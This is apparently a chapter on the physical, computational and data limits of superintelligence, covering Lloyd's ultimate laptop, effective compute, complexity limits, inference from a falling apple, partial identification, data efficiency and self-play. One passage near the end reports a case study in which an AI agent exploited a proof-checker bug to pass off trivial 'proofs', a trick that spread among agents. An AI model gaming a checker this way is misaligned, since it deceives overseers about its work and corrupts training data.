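Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, according to Lloyd, who used a more recent theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. It gives the shortest time in which a system with average energy *E* can change into a state that is distinguishable from the old one:

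shortest time = πħ / 2*E*

A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. One kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so its limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the limit, because each component then works more slowly.

Lloyd called a one-kilogram, one-litre computer at this limit the "ultimate laptop". It would do over 10^35 times as many operations as a brain of similar weight, and could store about 10^31 bits. But it would have to convert all of its mass into energy for computing, and its contents would resemble a nuclear explosion. Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone will ever build it. Some physicists have since argued that chaining operations together could get around this limit, but the practical obstacles matter far more than this disagreement.

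### The speed of light and the size of a mind

Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and each bit in the ultimate laptop could change more than a billion times in that time. Its parts would have to work mostly on their own, because any signal from the other side would be long out of date when it arrived.

The larger a machine is, the lower the thinking speed at which signal delays become a problem. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal can cross a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could be as closely connected as a brain if it thought at human speed. If it thought a million times faster, it would have to fit within 45 centimetres.

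Physics leaves far more room for a collective superintelligence than for a single, tightly connected one, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A computer that used all the Sun's energy might be as wide as the Earth's orbit, which light takes about 17 minutes to cross. To a part of it that thought a thousand times faster than a person, a message from the far side would seem to take more than eleven days, so the machine would be more like a civilisation that communicates by post than like one mind.

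### How much better could the software be?

Better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. Researchers account for this with a measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the same hardware provides ten times as much effective compute.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far software alone could improve before reaching its effective limits. In Forethought's summary of the calculation, a human brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Forethought assumed in March 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations. If GPT-6, once trained, got as much out of each operation as a person does, the person would have learned with 100,000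 times less computing. Software could therefore improve by at least five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000).

Davidson and Houlden add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because they think a better learner than the brain is possible. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and most of what they see and hear teaches them less than a good textbook would. Evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind trial and error, and those methods had to work in living tissue. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

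If better software cut the computation needed for training by 12 orders of magnitude, a run of 10^29 operations would shrink to 10^17, which the $10,000 chip of 2020 could finish in about 17 minutes. With a cut of 15 orders, the chip would need one second. A model with a trillion adjustable settings would then be trained with only 100 operations per setting, which is very hard to believe. The larger figures are more plausible if they mean that better software could get far more out of a huge training run. Effective compute treats getting the same result from less computation and getting a better result from a huge run as interchangeable, but they may not be.

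The starting point is uncertain too. With Carlsmith's full range, a human upbringing takes between 10^22 and 10^26 operations, and the first gap is three to seven orders of magnitude. The additional four to ten orders of magnitude came largely from interviews in which people guessed how big the gains might be. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two researchers called the estimates of the limits especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulations assumed.

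Forethought estimates room for 12 orders of magnitude of growth from software, six from chips and five from producing more chips on Earth, for a total of 23, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. The total is only as reliable as the software estimate, its largest part. Even a third of those 23 orders of magnitude would be a factor of tens of millions.

### What more computing buys

Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for how ability could grow with effective compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability if returns are logarithmic, but multiplies ability by ten if they are proportional. They conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so ability would rise by a fixed amount each year in the first case and tenfold in the second.

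Board games provided the earliest measurements. In experiments published in 1982, the computer scientist Ken Thompson matched versions of his chess machine Belle that looked different distances ahead against each other. Each extra half-move of look-ahead needed about five or six times as much computing and raised the machine's rating by very roughly 200 points, with smaller gains at greater depths. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs in the style of AlphaZero to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Ten times as much training added about 500 rating points over most of the range, but more training added nothing once a program played perfectly.

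These returns are logarithmic only because ratings are a logarithmic scale. Suppose a program considers ten options at each move and looks 12 moves ahead. Looking one move further takes ten times the computing, so a millionfold increase extends its search by only half, from 12 moves to 18. But if each extra move adds 200 rating points, the program is now rated 1,200 points above its old self. It should score 1,000 game points against that version for every one it concedes, compared with one for one between equal players.

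Language models show a similar contrast. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that a standard measure of a model's error in predicting text fell by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in training compute. If that continued, a millionfold increase would roughly halve the error. But METR's time horizon has recently been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, which is nearly as fast as effective compute. If both trends lasted six years, effective compute would grow a millionfold and the horizon about 260,000-fold.

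The second comparison is loose, because two quantities that grow in the same years needn't depend on each other. Effective compute may also have grown faster than tenfold a year, which would make the returns smaller. Genewein and colleagues add that scaling laws have predicted results very well over limited ranges but sometimes fail. They also say that extra computing achieves little if a program uses it only for brute-force search. Chess programs improved so much because their programmers also made the search more selective.

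Whether the returns to compute are diminishing depends on the scale used to measure them. A small improvement in prediction can let a machine finish a project that it would otherwise fail halfway through.

### Problems that grow too fast

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A round trip through 50 cities has about 3 × 10^62 possible routes. If the ultimate laptop checked every route, using one operation for each, it would need almost 18,000 years to find the shortest. With 60 cities, it would need 4 × 10^21 years.

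The technologist Ramez Naam has used this kind of growth to argue against an intelligence explosion. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 per cent of the AI's level, so progress stalls. The argument applies to how fast machines could improve with fixed resources, and applies less to how far they could get with more hardware and time.

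A broader version of the argument holds that most important problems are this hard, so even the best mind could solve only slightly larger ones than people can. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen disputes nearly every step in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity theory's best-known results concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical problems rarely involve either. Programs that skip hopeless routes have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length.

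An intelligent agent can also change the problem. If a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way, its owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Branwen adds that complexity theory deliberately ignores how fast a machine is, so even if a problem's difficulty grows at the same rate for a person and a computer, they can still differ enormously in what they can do.

How much speed helps depends on the problem. If each item added to a problem doubles the work, a million times more computing lets a machine handle only 20 more items. That supports the sceptics' claim that the best mind would solve only slightly larger problems. It doesn't support their next claim, that the benefits would also be slight, because 20 more items could be the difference between a drug that works and one that doesn't.

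One reader of *Complexity No Bar to AI* replied on the forum LessWrong that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. This seems right, because some problems are hard even to approximate. One example is finding the largest group of people in a big network who all know each other. No known efficient method can guarantee a group anywhere near that size in the worst case.

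Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. A 512-bit encryption key has about 10^154 possible values. A quantum computer could search them in roughly the square root of that number of steps, but even the ultimate laptop would need more than 10^18 years. A superintelligence might never break a good cipher by searching for the key, but it might not have to. Branwen points out that the US National Security Agency gets around strong ciphers by stealing keys and tampering with computers while they are being shipped.

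Nobody has proved that most of these problems are as hard as they look. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size in the worst case. These refutations may well contain mistakes, but if one is correct, some problems that now seem out of reach for any mind could be easier than researchers expected.

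### Questions without a general method

Turing proved that no general method can identify every program that runs forever. This limit is firmer because extra speed or memory cannot overcome it. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from it.

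Both results leave individual cases open. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers finished working out which Turing machines with five internal states eventually stop when started on a blank tape. For machines with 745 states, the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot settle every case. Between those sizes, a better mind may settle many cases that people can't. It might also find convincing new axioms that settle more, but it would still have no method that works for every Turing machine.

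These limits apply to people as well as machines, so they don't prevent a machine from being far ahead of people. They are also of little use for predicting particular achievements. Genewein and colleagues note that we can't determine from any of the known limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

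## How much a superior mind could infer from limited data

A machine with all the computing power it needs can still lack the data to answer a question. But people often miss what their data already imply, so a better mind might learn far more from the same observations. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the boldest well-known claim of this kind, that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple.

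### Three frames of a falling apple

The claim is part of the moral of a short story. Stars all over the galaxy begin to flicker in a pattern that reaches Earth at one bit a second. After about a month and a half, people have received a grid of 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Another grid arrives every ten years. The average IQ in this world is 140 by our standards, and its scientists work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. By the fifth grid, they can predict the next picture almost exactly. The humans in the story stand for the superintelligence, and each grid stands for one frame from the webcam.

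The argument has three steps:

1. The laws of physics are short, and people can invent the mathematics they need without any data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces about sixty years before Einstein used it.
2. A few frames of video contain far more bits than it takes to write down those laws.
3. A mind that could compare every simple set of laws with the frames would therefore find ours among the candidates.

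Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the machine would be sure of general relativity, or even prefer it to Newton's theory. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but he thinks the limit is far above anything people have achieved. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to making full use of its senses.

"Considering" general relativity could mean very little, since a machine that explored geometry for its own sake might write down Einstein's equations without a webcam. The claim is interesting only if the three frames make the theory likely enough to be worth the machine's attention.

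### How much a bit of evidence can do

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each bit rules out half of the possibilities, so *n* bits can single out one of at most 2^*n* equally likely hypotheses. For example, seven bits are enough to identify a whole number from 1 to 128, because 2^7 is 128.

Most questions are less informative than this. *Less Evidence is Better*, a page from the University of Pittsburgh, gives the average information in an answer, known as its entropy:

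information in bits = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*

Here *p* is the probability of a yes and *q* the probability of a no. Asking whether the number is above 64 gives exactly one bit. Asking whether it is prime gives 0.80 bits on average, since only 31 of the 128 numbers are prime, and asking whether it is divisible by 7 gives 0.59. Asking whether it is 57 gives only 0.07 bits on average, although a lucky yes gives seven bits, as many as seven questions that each halve the possibilities.

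Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to scientific theories in an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*. A scientist choosing among a hundred million theories needs about 27 bits of evidence before the right one becomes more likely than not. Most of that evidence goes into finding the theory, so a scientist with good reasons for proposing one has already used a lot of evidence. The limit on how many mistakes Solomonoff's predictor can make also comes from repeatedly halving the possibilities.

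According to a reader in the online discussion *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, Yudkowsky puts the length of the laws of physics at about 500 bits. Three frames from a basic webcam (640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits per pixel) come to 22 million bits, about 44,000 times as many.

But most of those 22 million bits are not evidence about gravity. Many repeat what neighbouring pixels or the previous frame already showed, and others record the colour of the apple or the grain of a table. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no evidence about it.

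### When two theories predict the same thing

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data under theory A / chance of the data under theory B)

If the data are equally likely under both theories, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a machine sees an apple speed up as it falls and considers three explanations, with probabilities made up for illustration.

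| Theory | Probability before | Chance of these frames if the theory is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground pulls everything down with the same acceleration | 60% | 0.5 | 85% |
| Newton's gravity, with a huge planet below the picture | 10% | 0.5 | 14% |
| Things fall at a steady speed | 30% | 0.005 | 0.4% |

The frames almost eliminate the third theory, but the constant pull stays six times as likely as Newton's gravity. Neither a thousand more frames nor a thousand years of calculating what each theory predicts would change those odds.

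The two theories differ slightly. In Newton's theory, gravity gets stronger closer to the Earth, so an apple that falls one metre ends up about 50 billionths of a metre lower than it would under a constant pull. If the webcam's picture is a metre high, each pixel covers about two millimetres, 40,000 times that difference, so both theories predict the same pixels. Telling them apart takes a different kind of observation, such as a careful measurement of gravity at the top of a mountain.

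Thinking can still change the probabilities in the first column. A physicist might discover that Newton's theory follows from some deeper principle, or that the constant pull contradicts something else in the picture. An ideal reasoner would have worked this out before the first frame arrived, but a real one may need years. Much of the dispute over the apple is about how far such thinking could go.

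### Simpler laws that fit the footage

The fullest published reply is a 2023 article by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. titotal takes the claim to mean that the frames would make Newton's theory highly probable and general relativity fairly probable, and agrees that the first few frames would be enormously informative. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, a machine could infer that the apple was a solid object in three-dimensional space, and a third frame could reveal that its speed was changing. But the amount each new frame adds shrinks quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

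Many simple laws could explain why a falling apple speeds up. The ground might exert a constant force, the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or objects might naturally accelerate until something stops them. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier, and whose centre is millions of times further away, than anything in the picture.

Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton's law of gravity, because they don't visibly move toward each other. Apples of 100 grams placed half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^−12 newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass, but a webcam couldn't detect either distance.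 Henry Cavendish, who measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a room protected from draughts.

General relativity is even harder to detect. The evidence that favoured it over Newton's theory included a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century, which astronomers found only after generations of telescope observations.

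titotal also played a trick on readers by inviting them to deduce general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, both of which were computer graphics. Neither of the programs that produced them contained Newton's gravity or Einstein's. The trick is a good reply to anyone who thinks that such pictures imply general relativity. It is less effective against the claim that a machine would consider the theory, since a machine can reasonably consider a theory that turns out to be false.

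Another reply, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes what the data imply from what a real machine could work out. If somebody says only that the first of their three siblings is male and the second female, no mind can tell the sex of the third. Even when the data determine an answer, finding it may take more computation than any machine can do, as with the shortest route through many cities. The essay concludes that every learner has to build on earlier knowledge, and that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible. That last conclusion is too strong, because AIXI, though impossible to build, starts with only a general preference for simplicity.

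### Prior knowledge and simplicity

Defenders of the claim question whether Newton's theory is really simpler. One reader of titotal's article argued in the same discussion that Newton's theory and general relativity both predict the force people observe between everyday objects, so the observation doesn't favour either. Einstein's equations fit on one line:

*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν + Λ*g*μν = κ*T*μν

People find general relativity hard because they have to learn the geometry behind it, but a machine might find curved spaces as natural as we find flat ones. titotal replied that the theory looks natural only to someone who already knows about the speed of light and electromagnetism, which Einstein did and the machine wouldn't.

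If general relativity takes 100 bits more to write than a constant pull, Solomonoff's prior sets the odds against it at about 10^30 to one, and the apple's fall does not improve those odds. The theory would have to make up for the extra bits by explaining something else in the picture. Defenders suggest that it could, because a complete theory also has to produce light, chemistry and plants, and a world with only Newton's mechanics might not contain apples.

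An unlimited reasoner could perhaps infer the laws of physics from three camera frames, but a complete theory of those frames also has to specify where the camera is and how it turns light into numbers. One reader thought this description would be much longer than the laws themselves, so a machine might save more bits by simplifying it than by finding the right physics. Nobody has done the calculation, but three frames seem very unlikely to be enough for any machine people could build.

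A mind is much more likely to learn a lot from little data if it already knows a lot. If a star dims by 1 per cent every few days, an astronomer can infer that a planet about a tenth as wide as the star is passing in front of it, and can work out the size of its orbit. The data are only a short list of brightness readings, and the rest comes from what astronomers already know about light and gravity.

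A superintelligence trained on the human record would start with this kind of knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that it could often find its answer in old data. They point out that Mercury's orbit already supported general relativity before astronomers tested the theory during the 1919 solar eclipse. Scientists gave this evidence less weight because they knew about the orbit before Einstein proposed his theory. Discounting earlier evidence protects them from fitting theories to known results, but a more careful reasoner might not need to do it.

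This is a better argument than the one about the apple, and more relevant to real machines, but it still depends on somebody having made the right observations. Einstein could explain the drift in Mercury's orbit because astronomers had measured it.

### Patients who took the other drug

In economics, an identification problem is a question that more data of the same kind can't settle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, uses such problems to examine whether AI is likely to outperform people at decisions based on incomplete data.

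One of their main cases is the choice between two treatments. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with some illness take drug A, and 70 per cent of them recover. The other 40 per cent take drug B, and half of them recover. A looks better, but doctors may have given B to the sicker patients. To compare the drugs fairly, we would need to know how everyone would have done on each:

recovery rate if everyone took A = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × *u*

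Here *u* is the share of B's patients who would have recovered on A. Nobody can observe it, because those patients took B. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the recovery rate if every patient took A could be from 42 to 82 per cent. The same reasoning gives 20 to 80 per cent for B. Records of a billion patients would give the same ranges as records of a few thousand, if the percentages were the same.

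Manski and others developed a method called partial identification for such cases. An analyst first works out what the data show without assumptions, then adds assumptions gradually to see how much each one narrows the answer. For example, the analyst might assume that if the patients who took drug A had taken drug B instead, their recovery rate would have been within 10 percentage points of the rate among patients who did take drug B.

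| Largest assumed difference between the two groups on the same drug | Everyone takes A | Everyone takes B |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 42–82% | 20–80% |
| 30 points | 58–82% | 32–68% |
| 20 points | 62–78% | 38–62% |
| 10 points | 66–74% | 44–56% |
| No difference | 70% | 50% |

A is the better choice if the difference is less than 20 points. If it could be larger, the data don't determine which choice is better. Stronger assumptions give more precise answers but are harder to believe, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

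A doctor still has to prescribe something. One rule, called minimax regret, is to choose the drug whose largest possible loss, compared with the better choice, is smallest. With no assumptions, giving everyone A could be up to 38 points worse than giving everyone B, while giving everyone B could be up to 62 points worse than giving everyone A. The rule therefore favours A, but it removes none of the uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski stress that several rules are reasonable and that there is no agreed way to choose between them.

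Election polls have a more extreme form of the problem. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

A superior mind could narrow these ranges if it knew something relevant. It might learn from the doctors' notes why they chose B, or know enough about how the drugs work to predict who would respond to A. It might also notice that an old study in another country had already answered the question. But if nothing in the records or the rest of its knowledge bears on *u*, further thought won't narrow the range. It would need a new kind of data, for example from a trial that assigns the drugs by coin toss. Even a perfect trial would leave some uncertainty about which patients will recover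 if that depends on infections or accidents that haven't happened yet.

Dominitz and Manski go further and argue that AI based on present machine learning is not on course to surpass people at choosing credible assumptions. They cite published machine-learning methods, which usually fill in missing data by assuming that missing cases resemble similar observed ones. They found no published method that used partial identification. They don't rule out that a future form of AI could do better.

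Their argument that data alone can't settle such questions applies to every mind, but their evidence about AI is weaker. It concerns the methods researchers use to fill gaps in data, so we can infer little from it about how well a language model would reason if asked about the missing patients. A computer can easily do the calculations in the table, and current models can read the literature on partial identification. A fairer test would give people and machines the same incomplete data, ask for their assumptions, and compare these with outcomes the examiner already knew.

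### Words heard and words read

Language allows a rough comparison of how much people and machines learn from the same amount of data. Researchers estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. Developers measure a language model's training data in tokens, and a token of English text is about three-quarters of a word.

| Learner | Words | Compared with a twelve-year-old who has heard 84 million |
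|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 2,700 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 11 trillion | 130,000 times |

Somebody who read 250 words a minute without ever stopping would need more than 80,000 years to get through Llama's training text.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In the organisers' tests of grammar and simple language understanding, the first year's best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 the best-performing model learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

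This is good evidence that learning grammar doesn't require trillions of words. But the winning models are far worse than a twelve-year-old at conversation and reasoning, and they learned more from their data partly by using more computing. In 2024 the organisers found a strong relationship between the computing an entry used and its score. Many entrants trained on the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The 2025 rules limited training to ten passes through the data.

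### Is the comparison fair?

A large model also learns much more than a child does, including dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. Many of the 11 trillion words it trains on cover things no twelve-year-old knows, so comparing word counts exaggerates how much more efficiently the child learns.

Children also don't start from nothing. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that evolution gave people a great deal of built-in knowledge, including a readiness to recognise faces and learn language, and that this should count as part of their training. Evolution selected among an enormous number of bodies and brains, but could pass on the results only through the genome, which holds at most 750 megabytes.

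At six bytes a word, the 84 million words of a childhood take up about 500 megabytes, and Llama's training text takes up about 67 million megabytes. Even if the whole genome counted as data about language, the child would have about 50,000 times less data than the model. Evolution could still be important, because a good learning method can be short and still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. If evolution mainly contributed such a method, engineers might be able to find one too.

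The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that young children take in more data through their senses than language models get from text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to 115 million megabytes, more than all the text used to train the language model Llama.

Most of what a child sees is highly repetitive, so the total amount of visual data is a poor measure of how much a child could learn from it. Children who are blind from birth usually still learn to speak fluently, which suggests that sight isn't what lets children learn a language from so few words. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models, though better methods may yet learn more from images.

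Children can also choose much of their data. A child who wonders what something is called can ask, while a model in ordinary training is given the next sentence whether or not it contains anything new. As in the number game, well-chosen questions can make a learner far more efficient even if it gets no better at using each answer.

### How much better could machines get?

If a machine learned as much from each word as a child does, it might need between a thousand and a hundred thousand times less text than present models. The lower end is easier to defend, because a large model learns so much that a child doesn't. Children already learn at this rate, so it is possible, though perhaps only with a body, a family and a brain shaped by evolution.

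Machines have already caught up with people at learning some video games from limited data. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each, and its median score was slightly above that of human testers who had practised for a similar time. It came close to the results of DeepMind's 2015 program with 1/500 as much play. EfficientZero learned a model of how each game worked and used it to plan moves, so it replaced experience with computing. The games are simple, but the human testers could also draw on a lifetime of other experience.

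Nobody knows how much more than people a superior mind could infer from the same data. Natural selection favoured fast learners, so human learning may be close to the practical limit in some areas, such as recognising faces or learning a first language. It is less likely to be near that limit in mathematics or molecular biology, which our ancestors never had to learn. More efficient learning would help most where data are scarce but informative, as with a rare disease that doctors have described in only a few hundred case reports. A machine that learned 1,000 times more efficiently than people might find a pattern in those reports that people would need hundreds of thousands of cases to see, provided the reports included the relevant details.

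## Where knowledge beyond the human record would come from

A superintelligence could outperform people by reasoning better from the same facts or by knowing more facts. If a human expert were told every fact the machine used, any part of its lead that disappeared would have come from knowledge, and the rest from reasoning. The two sometimes overlap. Someone who learns calculus, for example, gains both knowledge and a better way to reason. A machine can gain extra knowledge by reading what people have written, obtaining what they know but never published, generating its own data, or running experiments.

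### Reading the whole literature

PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, lists about 40 million papers. A person who read ten papers a day for forty years would read 146,000 of them, or less than half a per cent. About 270 such readers could cover the whole index. But some discoveries come from combining the findings of two papers, and if the readers divided the index without overlap, only about one pair of papers in 270 would have been read by the same person.

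Don Swanson made one in 1986. He was a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually in the cold, in which the blood vessels in their fingers narrow and the fingers turn white. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a search tool for biomedical researchers, describes how he connected the condition with fish oil:

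1. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. Other papers, which didn't mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

A small controlled trial in 1989 supported the idea for patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Fish oil delayed their attacks in the cold. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge" and found a link between magnesium and migraine in a similar way.

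None of the three steps takes unusual intelligence. The hard part is knowing which papers to put together. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program ranked everything that shared intermediate topics with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared topics and 1,512th by a statistical measure of how closely topics were related. A laboratory that tested one candidate a week would have taken almost 20 years to reach number 1,025. A machine that holds the whole literature therefore also needs to reason well about which links are plausible.

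Language models can supply some of that judgement. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, and *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from it. In one case the microbiologist José Penadés asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. Within two days it suggested that they use the tails of different viruses, the explanation his team had reached after years of work but not yet published. However, a 2023 paper by the team had reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had access to it. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had already been published, in different places.

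This is close to what Swanson did, and it suggests that AI can now do it much faster. Its reliability is harder to judge, because a few confirmed predictions don't show how many others failed.

Breadth of knowledge alone could give a machine a large lead over any individual in a field like medicine, where the relevant facts are numerous and scattered. Its lead would be smaller over tens of thousands of coordinated experts, the standard that Genewein and colleagues use, because together those experts have read nearly everything. In chess, breadth would give the machine no lead, since every player already knows the rules.

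### What nobody published

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. The design was in print, but he found no team that had built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful teams had all been in contact with people who already had one. Part of what they learned was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its owners can't fully put into words. Sometimes neither side noticed that knowledge was being passed on. For example, certain wires had to be short, and visitors who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered.

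Learning only from text leaves a similar gap in language models. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models represent about 4,400 words. The models came close to people on features such as how pleasant a word is, but much less close on features that involve the senses or movement. Models also trained on images did better on visual features, so other kinds of data can close part of the gap, though some skills may require a robot and a lot of practice.

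Other knowledge has been recorded but is not accessible. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared what journals had published about 12 antidepressants with the records manufacturers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. In the journals, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared to have positive results, but the agency's records showed positive results for only 51 per cent of all 74 trials. A machine that had read every journal would have formed the same false impression as human readers. By reasoning carefully, it might have suspected that some trials were missing, but it would have needed the agency's records to learn their results.

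The human record also lacks many local facts. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half-empty. Many of these facts are out of date within days, so nobody writes them down. To learn them, a superintelligence would have to ask people, install sensors or buy the data. A system that talked to millions of people every day would learn an enormous number of such facts, but a less intelligent system in the same position would have much of the same advantage.

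### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and random play, with no human games. In each position, its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates more closely match the search's results and the final result of the game. The next search starts from better estimates, and the cycle repeats.

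AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours, running on thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours.

DeepMind used an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, to compare self-play with human examples in Go. It trained one copy of the program's network on the games of strong human players and another through self-play. The first copy was better at predicting human moves, but the second was beating it within a day of training.

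The rules of chess determine which moves are best. Through self-play, AlphaZero worked out some of what those rules imply and stored it in its network. Much of its extra knowledge was therefore the result of earlier reasoning, and self-play produced no new facts about the outside world.

This worked because the program could check with certainty who had won. If the check is flawed, the same process can reward cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If someone had used the accepted "proofs" to train the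 next model, it would have learned the trick instead of better mathematics.

### Running out of human text

Self-generated data matter more as developers run short of human writing, a problem called the data wall. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 20 times the amount used to train Llama 3.1. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

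A model's own unfiltered writing is a poor replacement for human text as training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Each model reproduces common patterns and loses some of the rare ones, so the errors build up.

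A model's output can help train a better model if it is checked first. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in only 1 per cent of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and if a proof checker can identify the correct answer, developers can use it to train the next model. That model might succeed in 5 per cent of its attempts and be ready for harder problems. But if the first model has no chance of solving the problem, extra attempts produce no correct answer to train on.

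Genewein and colleagues conclude that the data wall, the limited supply of human-generated training data, may slow progress without stopping it, since more computing power can produce more simulations and checked answers. This argument is convincing for programming and mathematics, but less so for history or diplomacy, where there is no comparable way to check answers.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, because a system that imitates people also inherits their mistakes. A system that had learned to reason from experts 1,000 years ago, they write, might explain physical events in religious terms. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and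 then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

For tasks outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements from the world instead of a checker. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. These signals are slower and easier to misread than a checkmate. A pupil's marks may rise because the tutor taught well, because it taught only what was in the exam, or because the pupil had started practising with a native speaker. Silver and Sutton also accept that acting in the world takes time, and that a new drug would still need lengthy trials.

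### Experiments and simulations

Testing whether a drug makes mice live longer takes about three years, because that is roughly how long a long-lived mouse survives. Running the experiment in a thousand laboratories at once would make the result more precise but wouldn't speed it up. Genewein and colleagues call the general problem the "Embodied Bottleneck". Amdahl's law implies that as thinking gets faster, such waiting eventually takes up nearly all of the thinker's time.

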